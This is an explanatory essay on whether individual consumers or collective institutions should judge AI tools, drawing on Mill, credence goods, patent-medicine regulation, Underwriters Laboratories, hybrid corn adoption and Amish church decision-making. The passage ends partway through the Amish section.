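# Who should judge whether AI tools are worth adopting: individual consumers or collective institutions

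## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In individual assessment, each consumer decides, one product at a time, whether a new tool is useful enough to adopt. This is the usual arrangement in market economies, where buyers can try a product and keep or drop it without asking anyone's permission. Other arrangements give part of the decision to a testing organisation, a school, an employer, a religious community, a court or a regulator. The spread of artificial intelligence has revived an old argument about which arrangement suits which product, because many AI tools cost almost nothing to try but produce work whose quality can be hard to judge.

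### The case for letting each person decide

The case for letting individual consumers judge is that they have different purposes and can easily test a tool for themselves. A lawyer and a person writing in a second language want different things from the same software, so no committee can rank it for both. Each can spend an evening on a free trial and learn how well the tool fits their own work. Researchers on adoption call the ease of such small experiments trialability. *Diffusion of Innovations* (El Malouf and Bahemia, 2023), a review of the theory of that name, lists trialability among the features that make a new product spread faster.

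In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill gave reasons for letting people judge for themselves that hold even where trials are expensive. He argued that people care more about their own affairs than an official does. A government may know more than any single citizen, but it knows less than all of them together, and if it replaces their methods with its own, it loses the variety of methods they would have tried. Mill also thought that people who never have to judge for themselves become worse at judging. He therefore put the burden of proof on whoever proposed to interfere.

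Consumer surplus is the value buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Alfred Marshall illustrated the idea in *Principles of Economics* (1890) with a man who buys tea. The man would pay up to 20 shillings for his first pound of tea in a year, 14 for the second, and then 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2 for the pounds after that. At a price of 2 shillings a pound, he buys all seven. They are worth 59 shillings to him and cost him 14, so his surplus is 45 shillings. The calculation uses only the buyer's own valuation, so its accuracy depends on how well he judges tea.

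### Four conditions

Mill did not think the buyer was always right, and went on to list exceptions. The test below is this report's own, though it overlaps with several of them. Individual assessment works when users

1. can tell whether the tool helps them,
2. bear most of its costs,
3. can refuse it without penalty, and
4. can reverse a mistake.

Whether users can judge a product's quality depends largely on the type of good. Shoppers can inspect a search good, such as clothing, before they pay. Buyers learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. They cannot reliably judge the quality of a credence good even after using it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace the first two types to the economist Phillip Nelson in 1970 and the third to Michael Darby and Edi Karni in 1973. In their main example, a car repair, the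 owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. A dishonest mechanic can do more work than necessary, do too little, or charge for work that was never done.

Trial and error works well for choosing clothes and wine, but much less well for car repairs, because the owner learns little more from a second visit to the garage than from the first. Much expert advice is similarly hard to judge from experience, and people now get a lot of it from generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. According to consumer surveys cited in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), between 62% and 74% of younger American adults use generative AI to manage their money.

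People who cannot judge a product may also turn down a good one. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) describes a health worker who spent two years urging the 200 families of a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water but persuaded only eleven housewives. Rogers blamed mainly local custom, which reserved boiled water for the sick, and the health worker's neglect of the village's opinion leaders. But the villagers also could not see the germs, and one woman asked how creatures too small to feel could hurt a grown person.

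The condition about costs concerns externalities, which are costs or benefits of someone's choice that fall on other people, as when people on the pavement breathe a driver's exhaust. Mill had no word for this, but he wrote of acts meant only for a person's own benefit whose consequences reach the whole nation or later generations. A buyer can judge perfectly whether a product suits their own use and still fail to consider its effects on other people.

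Mill used the factory day to illustrate refusal. Suppose that all the workers in a trade would be better off working nine hours instead of ten, at nearly the same wage. A man who refuses the tenth hour on his own either finds no work or loses a tenth of his pay. So he keeps working ten hours, and an observer would be wrong to conclude that he prefers to. Mill was not recommending a law to limit the day to nine hours, but he pointed out that it would carry out the workers' judgement rather than overrule it. A century later, economists turned this insight into a general theory of separate choices.

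Being able to reverse a choice matters because a trial is useful only if the person can act on the result. Mill presumed in favour of individual judgement for choices that rest on experience and that later experience can correct. He excluded lifelong engagements, of which he considered marriage the most important. A monthly subscription, by contrast, is very easy to end.

### A writing assistant put to the test

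A writing assistant is a program that drafts, shortens or rewrites text. It is a fair everyday example because, of the 100 AI applications in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), the five that people had most experience with included improving the style of personal messages and office tasks such as drafting emails.

Trying an AI tool can change how useful people think it is. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) found that staff at an American state transport department rated Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, as significantly less useful after working with it, though their trust in it and intention to use it hardly changed. Among the 1,454 students in *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026), by contrast, usefulness ratings averaged 2.78 among non-users and 4.06 among those with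 more than two years' experience. That difference need not come from learning, since students who liked AI from the start may have kept using it. The transport study is better evidence that people learn from a trial, because it surveyed the same group before and after. But both studies recorded opinions and did not measure how much better or faster anyone's work became, so they don't show whether users can tell if a tool helps.

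A writer can see at once whether the assistant's draft has the right tone. Facts are harder to judge because, as earlier research reviewed in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) found, readers tend to take fluent and confident wording as a sign of accuracy. How well people can judge the output also depends on their abilities and what they already know. *More Than Just Access* (2026) studied blind and low-vision people who used generative AI to describe images and read documents aloud. They generally could not check the output themselves, and found checking easiest when they already knew the subject. One of them caught a wrong measurement through prior knowledge, without any warning from the system. So the assistant is an experience good when it polishes a letter about the writer's own holiday, and close to a credence good when it summarises a medical paper for a layperson.

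The other conditions are also met in some respects but not others. The user pays for the subscription and spends the time, but a colleague who receives a long, inaccurate memo has to check it. People who write birthday messages without AI are no worse off, while an employee whose manager expects twice as many reports may not feel free to decline the tool. A user can cancel in a minute, but cancelling does not recall an email already sent, and someone who has let the assistant do all the drafting for years may need some practice to write alone again.

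A single verdict on the product would therefore be a mistake, because the same program meets all four conditions when used for private correspondence but can fail most of them when used at work.

### Who takes the decision

In the 1983 edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers sorted decisions to adopt something new by who makes them. In an optional decision, each person chooses independently, as Peruvian housewives did when deciding whether to boil their water. In a collective decision, the members of a group choose by consensus, and usually all of them must then conform. For example, voters in some Californian cities and counties required solar water heating in every new home. In an authority decision, a few people with power, status or expertise choose and the rest carry it out. Rogers's example was the president of an electronics company who ordered all the male employees to wear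 white shirts and dark suits.

The same product can move from one kind of decision to another. American car owners once decided for themselves whether to install seat belts, and paid for them. A 1968 federal law required belts in all new cars but left people free not to fasten them. For 1974 models, the government also required a device that stopped the engine from starting until everyone in the front had buckled up. The public disliked it so much that Congress reversed the rule. One decision can also depend on an earlier one. In the early 1980s, a professor could choose to use a word processor only after the head of department had agreed to buy one. Similarly, some office workers can choose to use an AI tool only after their employer has paid for a licence.

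Other people influence optional decisions more than the name suggests. Rogers compared two Korean villages where the national family-planning programme had promoted contraception equally. Adoption was 57% in one village and 26% in the other, a difference Rogers attributed to neighbours and village leaders. In practice, individual assessment often means copying someone who seems to have judged well, which works only if someone in the chain of copying was able to judge.

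According to Rogers, authority decisions generally produce the fastest adoption, although people often circumvent them. Speed also depends on the authority. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of four ships bound for India. Those sailors stayed healthy, but scurvy had killed 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships by the halfway point of the voyage. The naval physician James Lind confirmed the value of citrus fruit in 1747. Rogers recounts that the British Navy did not adopt it until 1795, and the merchant marine followed in 1865.

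### The alternatives to individual assessment

Mill distinguished between a government issuing commands backed by penalties and a government giving advice or publishing information. Advice and information need much less justification, because people stay free to ignore them. The main alternatives to individual assessment can be divided in the same way.

| Alternative | Who judges | When | Does the result bind? |
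|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluation | A testing organisation, reviewer or public agency, once for many people | Usually after the product goes on sale | No |
| Group decision | The members or leaders of a community, school, workplace or profession | Before or after members begin to use the product | Yes, for members |
| Liability after harm | A court | After someone has suffered harm and sued | Yes, for the parties; other makers may take note |
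| Premarket approval | A public authority that must accept evidence about the product | Before any sale | Yes, for every seller and so for every buyer |

Shared evaluation takes the least choice away from the buyer, and it is useful because price is a poor guide to quality. A 1980 report from the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, drew on studies that compared prices with the ratings in consumer testing magazines. On a scale where 1 means that the more expensive product is always better and 0 means no relation, the average correlation was 0.36 for 1960 to 1967 and 0.27 for 1970 to 1977. But few people look for such ratings. An older working paper from the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, concluded that shoppers rarely sought out unbiased sources and searched little except when buying the most expensive durable goods. Those who do look may find advice that isn't based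 on testing. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Choice on the Internet* criticizes websites that recommend products they have never tried, and chatbots that offer one answer where a search page offered several. Consumer Reports has an interest in this complaint, since it has sold independent product information since 1936 and competes with both, but a buyer who sees a single answer does have less to compare.

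A group decision can solve a problem that better information cannot. Mill's factory workers already knew they wanted a shorter day, but they had no assurance that the others would keep to it. However, the decision also binds members who would have chosen differently for good reasons.

Liability leaves products on the market and makes the seller pay if they do damage. Dulleck and colleagues tested its effect in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Each customer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment and did not know which. A sufficient treatment was worth a fixed sum to the customer, and an insufficient one was worth nothing. Without any rules, a seller could supply the cheap treatment at the high price and keep the difference between price and cost. A customer who needed the expensive treatment then lost everything they had paid. The experimenters tested all sixteen combinations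 of four features: liability, which obliged the seller to supply a sufficient treatment; verifiability, which let customers see what they had received; reputation; and competition between sellers.

In the laboratory, liability made the crucial difference, while verifiability had at most a minor effect and reputation had little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers still often supplied too little. This weakens the case for relying on repeat custom and rival sellers to protect buyers who cannot judge for themselves. The experiment also overstates how well liability works in practice, because its rule made insufficient treatment impossible, which no court can do.

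In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell identified four factors for choosing between liability, which courts enforce, and regulation. Liability works less well when the party at fault could not pay for all the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue, as when harm is spread thinly across many people or is hard to trace to its source. Regulation works less well when the regulator knows less about the risk than the firm does. The fourth factor is administrative cost, since a court deals only with the disputes that reach it, whereas an approving authority must also examine harmless products. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also published in 1984, Shavell concluded that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

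Premarket approval, which is used for medicines, is the strictest of the four. It spares buyers from having to judge a product they may be unable to assess, but it also keeps the product, at least for a time, from buyers who would have judged it correctly. In practice, the alternatives combine. A regulator may need to approve a new drug before a hospital decides to stock it and a patient consents to take it, and a court may still hear a claim if the drug causes harm.

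### Useful to the user, good for everyone

Arguments about adoption often merge the question of whether a tool is useful to its user with the question of whether its spread is good for everyone. The answers can differ. Rogers gives an example from the work of the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp, in which missionaries brought steel axes to an Aboriginal community in Australia, expecting them to raise living standards. By this account, the axes also led to a breakdown of family structure, which no one could have foreseen by testing how well they cut wood.

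Research on adoption has tended to treat these questions as one. El Malouf and Bahemia list a "pro-innovation bias" among the criticisms that Rogers discussed, meaning that most studies implied everyone should adopt an innovation, quickly and without altering it. On that assumption, a high adoption rate is a success and a refusal is a problem to explain. Consumer surplus has a related gap, because it counts only what a product is worth to its buyers and leaves out people who breathe the exhaust from someone else's car.

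Some arguments against relying on the market also confuse a tool's usefulness to its user with its wider effects. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, makes such an argument in the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026). Thayer's reasons include national security, harm to children, political influence and the concentration of AI in a few companies. If Thayer is right, these are grounds for rules on those matters, but most have no bearing on whether an adult who finds a writing assistant helpful has judged it correctly.

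## Medicines and electrical goods that buyers could not judge, 1894–1938

Around 1900, Americans chose their own medicines in a market with almost no rules. Patent medicines were branded remedies on open sale, few of them actually patented. A witness told a congressional committee in 1906 that there were about 50,000 of them, according to the Pilgrim Hall museum's *Patent Medicine*. Sellers did not have to name the ingredients or show that a remedy worked. The FDA, which now regulates medicines, says the public accepted that buyers could and should look out for themselves.

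Buyers spent more on patent medicines even as useless remedies kept failing, whereas they would have spent less if they had learned from experience. In *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures*, the economic historian Werner Troesken (2010) put American spending on these medicines at 39 cents per person in 1810 and $44.89 in 1939, both in 2009 dollars. Spending per person grew 114-fold while output per person grew fivefold.

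### Why buyers of Peruna did not learn

Peruna, from Columbus, Ohio, was the most prominent patent medicine of 1905. The journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams reported in *The Great American Fraud* (1905), a series in *Collier's Weekly*, that it was roughly three parts water to one part almost pure alcohol. Its seven drugs made up less than half of one per cent, too little to have any effect. A bottle cost 15 to 18 cents to make and sold for a dollar. The owner, S. B. Hartman, advertised it for catarrh. The word usually meant a runny nose or inflamed throat, but Hartman's book also classed pneumonia as catarrh of the lungs and appendicitis as catarrh of the appendix. Hartman told Adams that no drug cured disease, except perhaps quinine for malaria, and credited Peruna's results to the patient's faith in it and to "gentle stimulation".

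A person who took Peruna for a cold usually got better, but Adams pointed out that most sick people recover whether or not they take a patent medicine. A patient could not tell from a single illness whether the medicine had helped, because that required knowing how the same illness would have gone without it. Other people's experience was no better a guide, because the makers printed grateful letters from those who recovered and heard nothing from those who died.

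The alcohol also made tired or anxious people feel better for a while, whether or not their illness improved. Since the makers of such tonics did not advertise what was in them, people who would never have touched whisky drank them daily. Adams retold a case from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in which a doctor diagnosed chronic alcoholism in a clergyman whose family believed he had never had a drink. The clergyman had been taking Peruna for tiredness. Adams wanted to end the trade and picked striking cases, but a government order supports him here. In August 1905 the Office of Indian Affairs banned licensed traders from selling Peruna to Native Americans because customers were using it to get drunk.

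People with incurable illnesses had a different reason to keep buying. In Troesken's model, a cure is worth *V* dollars to the patient, and *k* measures the patient's medical knowledge, with 1 for complete ignorance. After *f* failures, the patient puts the chance that the next remedy will work at 1/(*k* + *f*), and so will pay up to *V*/(*k* + *f*) for it. If *V* is $500 and *k* is 1, the patient will pay up to $250 after one failure, $167 after two and $125 after three. The amount never reaches zero, and even after 3,000 failures the patient will pay 16 cents for another remedy.

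Sales could even rise when medicines failed. Troesken imagines four people who fall ill, one in each of four periods. If the medicines work, each person buys one bottle, and the makers sell four in all. If the medicines never work, each patient keeps buying a bottle every period in search of a cure, and the makers sell ten.

This model assumes that nobody gets well by chance, so it fits kidney disease better than colds. Troesken doubts that addiction explains why the trade lasted so long, since fewer than a quarter of the remedies on sale in 1879 contained drugs such as morphine or opium. He gives more weight to laxatives, sedatives and stimulants, whose effects patients could feel and mistake for progress. Some cancer cures burned the skin, and patients took this as a sign that the medicine was eating away the tumour.

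Some remedies did help some people. Historians rarely question the standard picture of quacks and gullible customers, according to Points, a blog on the history of alcohol and drugs. Troesken largely accepts that picture but notes that nearly all sarsaparilla tonics contained potassium iodide, which can relieve an underactive thyroid. Praise from the people these tonics helped misled others with quite different illnesses into buying them too.

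Outsiders could have given patients the information they lacked, but they often had reasons to keep quiet. F. J. Cheney, who sold Hall's Catarrh Cure, put a clause in his newspaper contracts that cancelled his advertising if a hostile law passed. He boasted to other makers that he had once reminded about forty papers of the clause and that all of them ran articles against a bill within a week. Adams also found that chemists at New York City's health department had detected dangerous amounts of cocaine in several catarrh powders more than two years earlier. The department had paid for the analyses but never published them.

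### Labels without tests, 1906–1912

The Pure Food and Drug Act of June 1906 made it a crime to ship misbranded medicines across state lines. According to the FDA, labels had to state the amount of any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine. They also could not contain false or misleading statements about the product. Makers could keep other ingredients secret and did not need permission to start selling.

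The Act left buyers to work out what the label meant. A teetotaller could now see how much alcohol a tonic contained. Parents had a harder task with the "soothing syrups" sold for crying babies, which contained morphine, heroin or opium, because they had to know what dose would harm or addict an infant. The National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs* notes that the Act required makers only to declare the narcotic and the dose, and that the syrups remained legal to sell over the counter until a federal narcotics law of 1914.

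Enforcement also relied on makers' goodwill. Harvey Wiley, the chemist who ran the federal bureau in charge, believed that offenders would reform once his staff explained the violation to them, according to *Commemorating the 80th Anniversary* (Junod, 2018), a speech about the law that replaced the Act in 1938. He also focused the bureau mostly on food, which he considered the greater danger.

The ban on false statements did not cover what patients most wanted to know, which was whether a medicine worked. A seller named Johnson shipped "Cancerine" tablets and other products from Missouri to Washington, D.C., as a "Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer". The government charged that he knew his claims of a cure were false. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the labels were misleading but still ruled for Johnson. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes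 wrote that the Act covered false statements about what a medicine was, possibly including its strength and purity, but not about what it would do.

Holmes noted that the Act's specific examples of misbranding, such as selling one product under another's name, all concerned identity. He added that Congress had left the initial decision to government chemists, who could analyse a bottle's contents but were an odd choice to judge medical effects. He also thought Congress was unlikely to set standards "in regions where opinions are far apart". Three justices dissented.

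Johnson's labels also carried the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act". A buyer could easily have taken this for an official endorsement of the claim to cure cancer, although the Court read the Act as not covering such claims. That buyer may have been worse off than if there had been no law at all.

Congress responded in August 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned false and fraudulent claims of a cure on labels. That December the government moved to seize Eckman's Alterative, a remedy sold for tuberculosis. In *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States*, the Supreme Court found the charges sufficient because they alleged both that the claims were false and that the seller intended to deceive. The need to prove intent weakened the amendment, because sellers could keep selling a worthless remedy if they sincerely believed in it or if prosecutors could not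 prove that they didn't. Patients again had to judge for themselves whether it worked.

By the 1930s the FDA had assembled an exhibit of harmful or deceptive products that were still legal, which a reporter nicknamed "The American Chamber of Horrors". According to *Part II* of the FDA's official history, it included Banbar, a worthless diabetes treatment, and Radithor, a tonic whose radium slowly killed its users. The radium was Radithor's selling point, so a more honest label would not have protected its customers.

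### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Sulfanilamide was a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported demand for a liquid version. The firm's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical that causes kidney failure. Ballentine (1981) reports in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous, and sent out 633 shipments. The law did not require the company to test for toxicity.

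Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, counted 105 deaths. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, 71 of the dead were adults and 34 were children. Many of the children had only had sore throats.

Many of these patients had been more careful than Peruna's customers, since they had gone to a doctor. But the doctors could not judge the elixir either. One of them, A. S. Calhoun, had used the drug in other forms for years and considered the elixir's maker reputable. The elixir killed six of his patients, including his best friend. The label listed only sulfanilamide, according to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*, so even a doctor who read it carefully would have learned nothing about the solvent. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent, diethylene glycol, was toxic. Ballentine adds that a few simple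 animal tests would have shown that the elixir was lethal.

Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search for the remaining bottles. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the product as misbranded only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. This was a false statement about the contents, the one kind that the 1906 Act had always covered. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to act.

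A bill to replace the old law had been before Congress for five years. It passed after the deaths, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. A manufacturer now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Act also required adequate directions for use, banned false claims of a cure and authorised factory inspections. Wax describes this as changing the agency's job from confiscating adulterated drugs to overseeing the evaluation of new ones.

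The 1938 Act still left patients and their doctors to judge whether a new drug worked, a gap that Congress closed in 1962. It also meant that makers had to pay for safety studies and patients had to wait for the results. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, published in 2026, argues that lawmakers adopted animal testing in haste and that animals predict human reactions poorly. That is a serious objection to relying on such tests for every later drug, but a weak one to testing the elixir if Ballentine is right that simple animal experiments would have exposed its danger.

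### Insurers pay for tests

Information from a product test is a public good, because one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. No single buyer has much reason to fund it. In 1895 the organisation that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) carried out 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 each. Suppose that knowing which lamp socket was safe had been worth ten cents to a household. No household would have paid $40 to find out, though 400 households could have covered the cost together. Even then, each household would have been better off letting the others pay and asking them for the result.

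Fire insurers had a stronger reason to pay for testing, because each covered many buildings and lost money when any of them burned. Their interest in testing grew out of the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. According to UL's *The Engineer and the World's Fair* (2019), miles of new electrical wiring ran close to flammable plaster and jute, and insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. They brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect the wiring, and issued the policies partly because of his inspections. Merrill then opened a laboratory in Chicago, backed by insurers and some manufacturers. He started with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report on 24 March 1894, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *129 Years*.

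Electrical goods were hard for individual buyers to judge. A householder could see that a lamp lit up but not whether its wiring would overheat years later, and a fire could spread to neighbours who had no say in the purchase. Safety equipment was just as hard to judge, because a buyer might not find out whether it worked until there was an emergency. When a stage light set fire to Chicago's Iroquois Theater in 1903, the staff reached for extinguishers that turned out to be cheap tubes of baking soda. The fire killed 602 people.

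Merrill soon found that testing one sample was not enough, because a maker could submit a good one and then sell worse ones. From 1906, UL issued labels for individual products and sent inspectors to the factories. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 speech in which Merrill said that inspectors were visiting about 1,000 factories and that makers had used 40 million labels in the past year. About 60% of the work now took place outside the laboratory. For certain industries, UL also retested goods after months or years of use. Testers of AI products have a similar problem today, because developers can change the software after a test.

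UL separated financially from the insurers in 1917 and came to depend on fees from the manufacturers whose products it judged. This tempted it to be lenient, but several rules limited the temptation. Manufacturers paid whether or not their products passed, and about half of the products failed. UL did not work as a consultant on products that had failed. Councils of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, had to approve the findings, and members could have no business interest in the result. These details come from UL's own favourable history. But the insurers gave UL a good reason to be strict, because they used its label to assess risk and would have had no use for one that any product could get.

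Manufacturers paid the direct cost of testing, which they could pass on in their prices. In 1916, a test took a month on average. Testing was voluntary, but it acquired some of the force of a rule because refusing became expensive. Property owners who used labelled products could get lower insurance premiums, and fire-code writers relied on UL's results.

The label also covered only the hazards that UL looked for. UL's first report was on a type of asbestos paper, which Merrill found fireproof but too absorbent and a poor insulator. UL acknowledges in its history that its work and that of other fire experts later helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos slowed fires and saved lives, but the fire tests could not reveal that its dust was deadly to inhale.

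### Subscribers pay for tests

Buyers could not learn from a UL label whether a toaster made good toast or was worth its price. In *Your Money's Worth* (1927), Stuart Chase and the engineer Frederick Schlink argued that shoppers bought goods without knowing their quality, while the federal government tested the goods it bought for itself. Schlink turned a local consumers' club in White Plains, New York, into Consumers' Research, which sold test results to subscribers across the country. In 1935 its staff went on strike after he dismissed employees who had formed a union. Some of the strikers founded Consumers Union in 1936 and started the magazine now called *Consumer Reports*.

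Consumers Union took no advertising and bought the products it tested in ordinary shops, so manufacturers could not threaten to withdraw their money or supply an unusually good sample. This avoided the conflict of interest in UL's fees but left Consumers Union short of funds. At first it concentrated on cheap goods, such as soap and stockings, because it could not afford to buy and test cars.

Subscriptions only partly solve the public-good problem. A subscriber can lend the magazine to a neighbour, who then has no need to pay for it. The publisher could try to stop this, but serving an extra reader costs almost nothing, so shutting anyone out is wasteful. Consumers' Research asked its early subscribers to keep its ratings confidential, though mainly because it feared libel suits. Consumers Union also had trouble reaching new readers, since many newspapers and magazines refused to carry its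 advertisements. And the people most likely to subscribe were those who already shopped carefully.

Medicine never got a private system as strong as UL's. Merrill observed that life insurers had founded no laboratories to certify milk, spring water or food, though they too lost money when customers died early. The American Medical Association set up a council in 1905 to list reputable preparations, but makers could sell without its approval. The association's laboratory asked for samples of Elixir Sulfanilamide only after doctors in Tulsa reported that patients were dying. In October 1937 it identified the poison and issued a public warning.

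## Farmers who chose alone and Amish churches that chose together, 1910–1960

Corn seed was far easier to judge than patent medicine. A farmer could plant two kinds in the same field, give them the same care, and compare the harvests, a test Peruna's customers could never make. Most Iowa farmers changed their seed within about ten years, each deciding for his own land. Over roughly the same decades, Amish farmers decided together about telephones and tractors, and their churches' rulings bound every member.

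### Hybrid corn in two Iowa communities

Farmers had long saved seed from their best ears of wind-pollinated corn. To make hybrid seed, breeders fertilised corn plants with their own pollen for several generations and then crossed the resulting lines. The inbred plants were weak, but some of the crosses yielded more than ordinary corn. In 1918 Donald Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station showed that crossing two of these hybrids made the seed cheap enough to sell. In 1926 Henry A. Wallace, editor of an Iowa farm magazine, founded a company to sell it. Seed saved from a hybrid crop yielded much less the next year, so a farmer who switched had to buy new seed every spring.

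DTN Progressive Farmer's *Pioneer Turns 100* (2026), a history of Wallace's company, reports that hybrids grew on less than 1% of Iowa's corn land in 1932, 6% in 1935 and about 99% in 1942. The state's agricultural experiment station wanted to know why the seed had spread so fast, so that it could speed up the adoption of later inventions. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, the station paid for a study by the sociologist Bryce Ryan, who sent his assistant Neal Gross to interview 300 farmers around the towns of Scranton and Grand Junction. Rogers, whose theory of diffusion drew heavily on the study, gives the final sample as 259.

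The results, first published in 1943, showed that even a very good product spread slowly at first. *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, a later bulletin by Ryan and Gross on the same communities, reported that some farmers had used the seed for ten years or more before others tried it. *How Farm People Accept New Ideas* (1955), a report from Iowa's farm advisory service, put the average time from first hearing of hybrid corn to adopting it at seven years. According to Rogers, farmers usually began with a small plot and took another three or four years to plant all their corn land with hybrids. These figures are approximate because they rely on what farmers remembered years later.

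Farmers typically first heard of the seed from a salesman, but it was mostly neighbours who persuaded them to try it. Copying a neighbour was a sensible way to choose corn because, unlike a reader of Peruna's testimonials, a farmer driving past his neighbour's field saw the bad years as well as the good ones.

### Profit and the speed of adoption

The economist Zvi Griliches asked why hybrids spread faster in some places than in others. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the same S-shaped curve to figures from 31 states and 132 smaller districts:

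*P* = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

Here *P* is the percentage of corn land planted with hybrids in year *t*, *K* is its final level, *a* sets the starting date and *b* sets the speed of adoption. Growth is slow at first because few farmers have the seed, and slow at the end because few are left to switch. If *K* is 100% and *b* is 1, the share goes from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% in successive years. If *b* is 0.5, the rise from 12% to 88% takes eight years instead of four.

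Griliches found that how quickly farmers adopted hybrid corn depended largely on profit. Hybrids raised yields by a roughly constant percentage, so they added more bushels where land was already good, and more money where farms grew more corn. The yield before hybrids and the corn acreage per farm together explained between 61% and 69% of the variation in speed. Adding an index of farmers' living standards did not significantly improve the explanation. Iowa, with some of the best corn land, went from 10% to 90% hybrid corn in four years. Griliches concluded that farmers had behaved much as profit-seeking people would, given that news takes time to travel.

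He accepted that neighbours and social standing could explain which farmer in a district adopted hybrids first, but argued that they cancelled out when he compared whole regions. His data could not fully settle this because, as he pointed out, poor people and poor corn land tended to occur in the same places. Spot checks also showed no relationship between his three sets of figures on how much better hybrids were, so he relied mainly on yields from before hybrids arrived.

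### Public tests and free seed

Individual farmers relied heavily on other people's work when they made their decisions. In 1920 Wallace persuaded Iowa's state agronomist to set up the Iowa Corn Yield Tests. Until then, farmers and corn-show judges had often chosen seed by how handsome the ears looked. For the tests, a volunteer in each of twelve districts planted several varieties in adjacent fields, tended them all the same way and reported the yields. *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (Sutch 2008) compiled 166 comparisons from 1926 to 1940, and hybrids clearly did better in all but two.

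Higher yields from hybrid corn did not necessarily raise a farmer's income. From 1926 to 1933, hybrids yielded on average 9.3% more than ordinary corn in the tests, less than the 15% to 20% Griliches had assumed from later sources. The typical Iowa farmer harvested 38.2 bushels an acre, so he could expect about 3.6 bushels more. During the Depression, a bushel of hybrid seed cost $6 and planted two acres, so the seed cost $3 an acre. At the 1932 corn price of 32 cents a bushel, the extra crop was worth about $1.15 an acre. Sutch concluded that the early adopters had no clear economic reason to switch. But the result depends on the price of corn, because at the 80 to 85 cents of the late 1920s, the same extra crop would have roughly paid for seed at $6 a bushel.

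Sutch attributes early adoption largely to promotion. Wallace's company gave a farmer enough free seed for half his land and took half the extra crop in return. It usually offered this to one farmer on each lane, so the others could watch. It also handed out free eight-pound trial bags through respected local farmers, who earned money as its salesmen. Wallace became US Secretary of Agriculture in 1933 and kept a financial interest in the company. In 1936 his department's yearbook, which members of Congress sent to farmers in large numbers, carried a headline promising yields up to 35% higher.

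Droughts struck in 1934 and 1936. The president of another seed company recalled that in 1936 hybrids yielded about twice as much as other corn in many parts of Iowa. The next year, hybrids' share of the state's corn land rose by 21 percentage points. Better varieties followed, and from then on Griliches's and Sutch's explanations largely match, because the seed was plainly worth its price. They differ mainly on the earlier years, when only a small minority of farmers had switched.

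Public money also paid for much of the breeding. From 1925 the federal department and the Corn Belt experiment stations ran a joint programme and freely exchanged plants and results, which Griliches considered extremely important. He could not measure the influence of extension agents, the advisers agricultural colleges sent to farmers, because nobody had collected the data.

Even so, hybrid corn came close to meeting all four conditions for individual assessment. Farmers could see the difference once someone had planted a fair comparison. They paid for the seed themselves, and a farmer who refused it could go on planting his own. At first, he could go back to the old seed after one bad season. This became harder later because getting the most from hybrids meant investing in fertiliser and tractors.

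### How an Amish church decides

The Amish are a Christian group who baptise adults and keep apart from wider society. Donald Kraybill, a scholar of the Amish, told Michigan Public (2013) that the Amish see life on earth as part of a journey to heaven, and fear losing their way if they become too involved in the world. They judge a tool partly by what it would do to that way of life, and a person can learn little about that effect by trying the tool alone.

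Each church district, usually a few dozen families who live near one another and worship in each other's homes, decides which tools its members may use. Members follow the *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules on matters such as dress, transport and machinery. The process often begins when a member starts using something new, sometimes before a rule covers it. Neighbours see how it affects the family's work and habits, members discuss it, and the ministers may consult those of other districts. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised members meet to affirm the rules. They may make no rule about the tool, forbid it, or permit it only in certain places or for certain purposes. A neighbouring district can decide differently.

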